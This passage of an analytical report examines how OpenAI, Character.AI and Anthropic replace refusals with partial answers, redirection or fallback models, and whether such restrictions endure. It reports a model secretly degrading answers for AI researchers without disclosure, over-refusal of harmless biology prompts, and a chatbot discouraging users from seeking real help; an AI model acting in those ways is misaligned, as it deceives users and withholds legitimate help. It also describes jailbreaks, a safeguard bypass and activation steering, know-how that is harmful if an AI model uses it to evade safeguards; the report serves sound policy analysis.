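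Small leaks are rewarded even when the safety model makes no mistake, as long as the scale treats them as minor. Occasional mistakes about blatant violations matter less. A full answer that the safety model wrongly passed as safe would score 0.95, but this would have to happen more than 63% of the time before full answers scored better on average than safe partial ones.

OpenAI could remove the incentive to leak by giving every violation a score of zero. But a minor violation would then score the same as a complete recipe, so training would not reward the model for making its violations less serious.

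### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair that differed only in the type of safety training. The second was a pair of production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two differ in many other ways, including general ability, so any gap between them may have causes other than safety training.

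The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer each one four times. A reasoning model labelled the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from their wording, and graded each reply as safe or unsafe. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same overall. In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

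In the controlled comparison, however, malicious prompts about wrongdoing drew slightly less safe responses from the model with safe-completion training than from the one with refusal training. This is a predictable risk of the method, since trying to give an apparent criminal a useful answer can reveal harmful information that a bare refusal would not. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity.

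OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives similarly mixed results for GPT-5's faster version, which does not reason at length before replying. It was significantly safer than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests about wrongdoing, and OpenAI credits safe-completion training for this. But it was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged its failures on sexual exploitation to be of low severity.

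Human reviewers also assessed replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies without knowing which model wrote which. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they judged safety by their own standards.

| Measure | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
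| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The share of replies that reviewers rated plainly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. This is fairly good evidence that a partial answer can be more useful than a refusal without being more dangerous. However, as in the earlier studies of reply styles, the reviewers were judging answers they did not need themselves.

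Biology is a harder test, because most high-risk questions in the field also have legitimate uses. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The controlled models were equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

In the production pair, GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe replies than o3, and a smaller share of them were seriously harmful. An automated grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to be of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

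### How much value a partial answer keeps

The helpfulness scale roughly measures how much of the original value survives. A score of 1 means the reply was worthless to the user, as a hard refusal is. A 2 means it offered safety education or general guidance but no direct help with the task. A 3 means it did part of the task or offered concrete alternatives that advanced the user's goal, and a 4 means it did everything. If the steps are equal, which is a large assumption, a 3 keeps two-thirds of the value. The user in the earlier example, with a full value of 100 and a switching cost of 15, would then lose about 33 by staying, and so would leave.

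Users with plainly benign requests should lose nothing, because the policy lets the model answer in full. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training slightly raised scores on these requests. The main risk for these users is that the model mistakes their request for a harmful one.

Legitimate users with dual-use requests may gain or lose, depending on what answer they would have got before. Safe-completion might raise the helpfulness score from 1 to 3 for a technician whose wording made o3 refuse, but lower it from 4 to 3 for one who would have got a full answer, giving that technician more reason to try another product. The average scores don't capture this loss, because Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness only for safe replies. If a grader marked o3's full answer as unsafe, the average excluded it, even though an honest technician would have found it the most useful. The human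 comparisons did include unsafe replies, and safe-completion still won more of them, so the gains probably outweigh the losses across all users.

Malicious prompts showed the largest gain, of more than one point in the controlled pair, but much of the scale measures things that are of no use to a criminal. For example, warning a would-be shoplifter about the law earns a 2 and a bare refusal earns a 1, though the warning doesn't help them steal the earbuds.

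The labels also don't separate honest users from dishonest ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier tended to mark arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so part of the gain may have gone to people with legitimate purposes. A careful attacker will also write a prompt that looks dual-use. The results are consistent with a near-substitute that works as intended, but nobody directly measured how useful it was to honest users or to attackers.

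### General answers that are still dangerous

A safe-completion often stays general, on the assumption that an overview without steps does little harm. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this assumption on 20 models from several developers. They built 115 sets of prompts, each posing the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, graded the replies. The table covers replies to the ambiguous prompts, averaged across models. It leaves out outright refusals because they were too rare.

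| Form of reply | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

General answers were no safer than direct ones. An overview can reveal the mechanism or weak point that an attacker needs, even if it leaves out the procedure. Models did much better when they switched to a safer task and helped with it in detail, as GPT-5 did when it offered the technician a supplier checklist.

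The comparison has two weaknesses. The models chose the form of each reply, and they may have given general answers to the most dangerous questions, which would make such answers look worse than they are. OpenAI's policy also allows broad overviews, so the grader may have rejected some replies that OpenAI would accept.

If the pattern is real, it creates a problem for the idea of a near-substitute, because users may prefer the more dangerous style. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people much preferred vague partial answers to replies that declined and offered something safer. The vague answers resemble the style that *OpenSafeIntent* found to be dangerous, while the replies people liked much less resemble the safer style.

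Uppaal and colleagues also wrote four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt. On average, models replied safely to all five versions of a prompt in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, whether the reply was safe depended on the wording. OpenAI criticised refusal training for this same dependence on wording, and replacing refusals with partial answers has evidently not removed it from current models.

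Uppaal and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe replies a zero. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, averaged 0.56, the highest of the 20 models, against an overall average of 0.42. But its average safety was only about the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, although GPT-5.4 was more consistent across the versions of a task.

The researchers then took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of reply would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the right kind of reply but had not produced it. Rewarding small leaks during training could cause this behaviour, but so could other features of the training, and the test does not show which is responsible.

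The study's results on usefulness are more encouraging. When a model replied safely to both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task, its reply to the ambiguous one scored only 0.04 lower on average, which would be a 5% loss if the benign reply scored 0.80. A safe answer to an ambiguous request may thus be nearly as useful as an answer to a similar harmless one. This doesn't show that the safe answer is nearly as useful as the full answer to the ambiguous request, which the user would get from an unrestricted rival.

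### Steering a model without retraining it

Safe-completion training requires a developer to retrain the model. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as the model writes each reply.

The researchers first estimate two directions in the model's activation space. The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The alternative direction is the average for refusals that give a reason and a safe alternative minus the average for bare refusals. They then remove the part of the alternative direction that overlaps with the refusal direction.

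When a prompt arrives, ALTSTEER checks whether the model's activations point towards refusal on average, and does nothing if they don't. If they do, it adds both directions with strengths that change as the reply grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths at the i-th token (a word or part of a word) are

refusal = 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative = 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

At the start of the reply, the push towards refusal has a strength of 1.5 and the push towards an alternative has a strength of 1.0. By token 128 the strengths are 0.75 and 1.5, so the model has usually declined by the time the push towards an alternative becomes stronger.

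On four collections of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's replies that contained a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of those alternatives that leaked harmful content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered more alternatives, the share of all replies with a leaking alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. Steering only towards alternatives, without the initial refusal, led to leaks in 24.9% of alternatives.

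The prompts in this test were openly harmful, so most people sending them would have wanted the leaked harmful content, not the safe alternatives. The benefit also depends on the model. ALTSTEER adds some risk and almost no value for a model that already redirects users. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave safe alternatives in 84.3% of its replies without the method and 83.1% with it.

Other researchers have changed the reward or the prompt. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores a model's reasoning separately from its final answer, so that the model can think through a risky interpretation without having to refuse. A small model trained this way refused fewer harmless requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) instructs models to acknowledge the need behind a request, explain the problem and suggest something constructive. Automated judges, which two people had checked, found that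 this improved the quality of refusals on 500 test queries. Both papers show that developers have several cheap ways to make a restriction less frustrating, but neither paper tested whether users then stop looking for a way round it.

### Whether OpenAI has kept the method

Safe-completion training has lasted more than a year. All the GPT-5 models had it at launch, and in December 2025 OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. In September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reported the main safety results under the heading "Safe Completions", a term that now covered an AI agent's actions as well as its replies.

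The "safe completion rate" in the Astra card is the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies do not forbid. A bare refusal counts as a success, so a high rate doesn't show how often the model gives a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, calls a very similar measure "not_unsafe".

Refusals of harmless requests are more informative. The two cards include tests of how successive models respond to biology prompts without external filters. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

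| Model | Safe on severe-risk prompts | Safe on dual-use prompts | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts, so this kind of training does not guarantee that honest users keep most of the value. Over the next two versions, OpenAI almost eliminated these refusals, but safety on dual-use prompts fell by more than four points. One would expect this from a company under pressure to refuse less, although OpenAI says only that it trained the model further in areas where earlier ones had been weak. Astra then scored much higher on safety while refusing only slightly more harmless biology prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, across all topics,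 Astra improved on both measures.

OpenAI also relies on enforcement. Partial answers may be harmless alone but dangerous together, and the Astra card warns that users can spread the steps of a cyberattack across several sessions and accounts. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore used separate monitors to block some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. It also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk. These measures make the restriction harder to evade whether or not users are happy with the partial answers, so we can't credit the near-substitute alone for the restriction's survival.

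Hard refusals lasted a long time as well. OpenAI trained its models to either comply or refuse from at least the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 until GPT-5, more than two years later. It then dropped the broader ban on advice but kept the ban on detailed help with wrongdoing. A supporter of the claim could argue that OpenAI dropped the part of the restriction that blocked the most legitimate value. However, Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to newer reasoning models being better at making fine distinctions, and they did not measure whether the old refusals had been driving users away.

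## Redirecting users to help, another model or another product

Safe-completion gives users part of what they asked for, while redirection sends them to a person, a different model or a different product. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants rated redirection only slightly above a bare refusal, but they had no real need for the answer. Developers often redirect people who do have a real need, such as users in distress or teenagers attached to a chatbot.

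How much value redirected users keep depends on what they came for. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die may want company or information about a method, and a crisis helpline provides only the company. The outcome also depends on what triggers the redirect. A trigger that misses cases leaves people at risk without help, and one that is too sensitive redirects people who didn't need it.

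### Referring people in distress to human help

OpenAI's policies forbid ChatGPT from giving instructions for self-harm, and the company trains it to direct people who seem suicidal to crisis helplines and other professional help. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

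| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons used the August version of GPT-5. A reply counts as undesired if it falls short of OpenAI's own standard for such conversations. That standard covers much more than referral, such as not affirming a delusion, so a 65% fall in undesired replies does not measure how many more people were told about a helpline. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

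Some of the largest gains are probably due in part to how OpenAI chose its test cases. It built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier model was bound to score low. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports smaller improvements on older self-harm tests. The share of unsafe replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% for messages that expressed an intention to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11% for requests for instructions. These tests are deliberately hard, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

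OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT denies that this is possible, offers a breathing exercise, and suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or the American crisis line 988. It then invites the user to keep talking. Because the conversation can continue after the referral, a user who wanted somebody to talk to loses very little.

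Redirection works only if the safeguard stays reliable throughout the conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged a month earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations. In October the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

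Referring users to another product can fail badly. In late 2024, reporters from the news site Futurism tested Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters created by other users. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that some characters' descriptions advertised skill in suicide prevention. When the reporters said they wanted human help, one of these characters replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a real helpline.

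OpenAI also has a kind of referral that doesn't rely on the user's cooperation. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and they may get an alert if OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect signs of a serious safety risk. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that parents can't count on an alert.

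OpenAI's October figures all measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone called a helpline, confided in a friend or came to less harm. Researchers can't learn this from chat logs either, so they would have to ask the users.

A referral within a continuing chat is a near-substitute for people who want to talk. It can at most console people who want a method, so for them the safeguard has to work by making the information hard to get.

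OpenAI has so far strengthened this restriction. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, and in 2026 it introduced "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

OpenAI probably keeps this restriction mainly for reasons other than the quality of the referral. The restriction affects a fraction of a percent of users in any week, so OpenAI would gain little by dropping it. The company also faces a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, as ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes. Having little to gain and fearing liability would be enough reason for OpenAI to keep the safeguard even if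 nobody followed a referral.

### Switching sensitive conversations to another model

Redirection can also happen within a single chat, when one model takes over from another. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

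Many of the users this affected had deliberately chosen their model. GPT-5 had launched with a router, which automatically picks a model for each request. OpenAI soon restored manual selection and brought back the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes. A few weeks later, people who had gone back to GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages.

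Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users had grounds for complaint because OpenAI had overridden their choice of model and they had to ask to find out. The trigger was also broader than the example of acute distress in OpenAI's announcement, since Turley said the system could switch whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics".

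Even a narrow and accurate trigger would switch many people who were not in danger, because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (both figures are invented). It would correctly flag 450 messages and wrongly flag about 5,000, so more than nine in ten switches would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

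Within a week of Turley's statement, OpenAI changed where ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the 3 October update made GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling distress. ChatGPT then began to send sensitive conversations to Instant when the user had selected automatic switching or a model that doesn't reason at length. Users got replies sooner, which made the substitute better, but they still couldn't choose to stay with the model they had selected.

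OpenAI later gave users more control over a different kind of switching, which moves them to a reasoning model for harder questions. In December 2025 it stopped doing this automatically for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, "to maximize choice". In March 2026 it made this switching an optional setting for paying users. OpenAI did not mention sensitive conversations in either announcement, so the changes are not evidence that it gave up the safety routing.

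Whether the second model was a near-substitute depends on what the user valued. Someone who wanted sound advice in a bad moment probably lost nothing and may have gained, but a user who valued GPT-4o's particular manner lost it when it may have mattered most to them. OpenAI's safety scores don't measure this loss.

OpenAI kept the routing in place after the first wave of complaints. Its most contested use was switching users away from GPT-4o, the model they preferred, and that ended in February 2026 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. As far as the record shows, the users who had objected never accepted the substitute. OpenAI could keep the restriction without their agreement because it controlled which models ChatGPT offered.

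### Replacing open-ended chat with stories

Character.AI went further and decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters, and in October 2024 his mother sued the company. The company announced the change on 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first cap these users' chats at two hours a day, then lower the cap over the following weeks. The company also promised a new system for checking ages and other ways for teenagers to be creative with characters, such as making videos and stories.

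The main replacement was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes how a teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds. The company promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes it as an attempt to keep teenagers on the app while the company phased out chat, starting in the United States on 24 November.

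Stories kept the characters and the fiction, but teenagers could no longer write whatever they liked to a character and get a personal reply. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, groups their reasons for using it under "feels, fun and finding themselves". An interactive story can provide much of the fun, but it is a poor substitute for teenagers who want to talk through a bad day or try out an identity. The risk of dependence also seems greatest in these more personal uses.

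KnowTechie found both anger and relief among teenagers on the app's Reddit forum, where one user was mad about the change but also happy that it might end their addiction. A restriction can apparently suit some users even when the substitute is poor, because they already wanted to stop. The inequality in the first section covers such users only if V, the value they put on the restricted thing, includes their regret.

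Evading the limit took very little effort. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned around the time of the change that Character.AI asked users for their date of birth without verifying it, so users could easily enter a false one. The company had announced better age checks by then, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* still described enforcement as weak in April 2026 and noted anecdotal reports that young people were getting in. A teenager who lies about their age keeps their favourite characters and the full chat, so no rival app can offer them anything better. When c is this low, only an almost perfect substitute would keep people within the rules.

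Some Character.AI users did look for other platforms. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of their Reddit posts, has a category for discussions of moving, including tools that users built to help with the move. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, uses 1,306 quotations from the forum of a rival, Janitor AI, and 174 from one called CharacterAIrunaways. These sources show that rivals were available and that people discussed switching to them, but not how many minors switched or whether the limit was the reason, since adults also left over filters and other changes.

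Overall usage figures don't resolve the question either. In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general put the app's audience at more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states also counted 21 million American accounts and attributed 2.1 million of them to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). If minors also make up about a tenth of active users, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth even if all of them had left. Minors who gave a false age may also be counted as adults.

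Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but the limit on minors is unlikely to be the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

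The limit appears to have remained official policy through this period. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's notice to users about the bankruptcy, announced no change to it. The company was losing $8–9 million a month and had an obvious motive to win teenagers back. But it also had lawsuits to settle and regulators watching it, and a rule it could enforce loosely may have been the cheapest way to satisfy them. This would explain how the limit stayed in force while many of the people it covered may have ignored it.

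On 2 December 2026, Character.ai announced that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform at a bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says the buyer is committed to the app's safety standards. According to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026), the states want any sale to address child safety and age checks, and a hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the deal goes through.

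In August 2026 OpenAI gave teenagers a closer substitute, ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections but lets them keep chatting. OpenAI tries to enrol all young users automatically, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, so a false date of birth may not be enough to avoid it. Since January 2026 the company has estimated whether users are under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active, and misclassified adults can verify their age with a selfie. If near-substitutes make restrictions last, fewer teenagers should evade this version than evaded Character.AI's limit. But better age detection would have the same effect, so simply comparing the two products would not show which was responsible.

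## Passing restricted requests to a weaker model, with vetted access for specialists

OpenAI switched distressed users to a model it considered safer. Anthropic switches users between its Claude models to keep its strongest model from helping anyone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. If a request comes too close to those subjects, a less capable Claude model answers it. Users still get an answer to their question, but its value depends on how far the weaker model lags behind in that field.

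The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also offers approved organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Any gap between the two on the same test therefore comes from those safeguards, and roughly measures how much value they take away.

### How a fallback works

Classifiers check everything Fable reads, including every request, files, search results and saved memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and argued that an answer from Opus was a far better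 experience than a refusal from Fable.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a notice explains the switch and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Because the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. This helps a nurse whose question sounded like toxicology, but it equally helps someone trying to disguise a harmful request. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case the conversation pauses after a block and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

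Developers who build on Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves and include it in every request. Otherwise, their software receives a refusal when a classifier blocks a request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to limit the disruption. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus can continue from the text already written. If several AI agents share a job, only the agent that triggered the block moves to Opus. The API's response names the model that answered, but people who use Claude inside another company's product may not learn of a switch unless that company tells them.

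At launch, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This average doesn't show how often specialists were affected, because a few professions account for most of the blocked topics. If 4% of users worked in biology or security and hit a block in every session, while nobody else ever did, 96% of sessions would still have no fallback, assuming everyone used Fable equally often.

### The safety margin

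Fable's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. To explain why, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a line from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. A classifier set to start blocking at the first ambiguous requests would let some of them through by mistake. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably benign, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

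The margin also limits the harm from some attacks. A jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, often works for only one narrow kind of request. If that kind of request falls inside the margin, the attacker probably gets only harmless answers.

The existence of a fallback affects how wide the margin should be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage if Fable answers a harmful one, and f the loss to a user when the classifier blocks a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

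p × H > (1 − p) × f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 10,000 and a user loses 10 from a hard refusal. The developer should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback reduces the user's loss to 1, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, provided the weaker model does no harm of its own. A good substitute can therefore lead a developer to restrict more requests, because each mistaken block does less damage to its relations with users.

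Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers keep Fable's most dangerous skills out of reach. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tests. An external programme that paid people to find flaws produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful help, in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. But Anthropic ran the hacking tests in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus, so they measured only the help an attacker gets from Fable, not the help that Opus then provides.

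A fallback also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the stronger model, unlike filtering the training data, so its protection lasts only as long as the classifiers work.

### Why almost all biology was off limits at first

Anthropic launched Fable with nearly every biology question blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and might give a weapons developer help unavailable elsewhere. It is also hard to tell beneficial biology research from harmful research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

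Anthropic estimates that the research needed for a classifier that could tell a patient's question from a weapons developer's would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It chose to release the model sooner and block too many requests, although it expected this to frustrate legitimate biology users.

The fallback therefore let Anthropic avoid a delay and gave users an answer. The company could sell its best model to programmers and analysts in June while biologists continued with Opus. The launch would have been harder to defend if the model had refused restricted requests instead of passing them to Opus, because a customer with an occasional medical question would have received no answer.

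### Charging for blocked requests

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before Fable had written anything. It also charged less for switching to Opus. A model that takes over a conversation has to process all of it afresh, which is normally billed at 1.25 to 2 times the basic input price. Anthropic instead charged 10% of the basic price, the rate for text that Opus had already processed.

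By September 2026, Anthropic had begun charging for blocked requests that produced no output if they were flagged for biology, distillation or work on frontier language models. Requests blocked for cybersecurity remained free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies where the false positive rate is lowest.

Charging for blocked requests raises c in the first section's inequality for people who probe the classifier. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a blocked 100,000-token request costs $0.80, and 10,000 such requests cost $8,000. An honest researcher who is occasionally blocked pays very little, but still pays for a request Fable didn't answer, and pays again if Opus answers it.

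### Weakening replies in secret

One of Fable's original restrictions had no visible fallback. Anthropic disclosed in its technical documentation for the launch that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, so the company let affected users believe that a worse answer was Fable's best.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) recounts the huge outcry that followed. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

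Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the developer has to make it robust before release, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly than a visible one and would affect very few harmless requests. People objected anyway, so lost usefulness was probably not their main complaint. A researcher who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether Fable had reached its limits or Anthropic had weakened it.

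Unlike Fable's users, participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues never learned that their partial answers had left something out. The concealment from Fable's users lasted two days.

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category, but the restriction still applies to a narrow set of tasks on Fable 5.2, such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines. Anthropic later added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5, a newer model in its less restricted line. Disclosing the restriction and providing a fallback were enough to end the immediate crisis, but nobody has measured whether the affected researchers were satisfied or used another company's model.

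### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

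Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government was concerned about national security. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the evidence showed only a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do the same things. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

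Anthropic later tested its objection and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws as Fable did in the report. In that case the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, because unrestricted rival models could already find the flaws. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks partly by this standard. A technique would score low on capability gain if existing tools, including weaker AI models, could achieve the same result. The rating would also depend on the range of tasks the technique unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

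Despite its objections, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

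The suspension fits poorly with the claim that restrictions last when a near-substitute is available. Users had a reasonable alternative throughout, since Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best model until three days before the order. Enforcement was also strong, since nobody could use Fable through Anthropic during the suspension. Yet the restriction ended after 18 days. Its main burden fell on Anthropic, which had to withdraw a new product from a market of hundreds of millions of people, and having Opus available did not solve that problem.

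The stricter classifier gave the government some of the protection it wanted and let Anthropic sell the model again. For the parties who controlled the restriction, it could be considered a near-substitute, but it replaced the broad restriction with a narrower one.

### What Anthropic loosened afterwards

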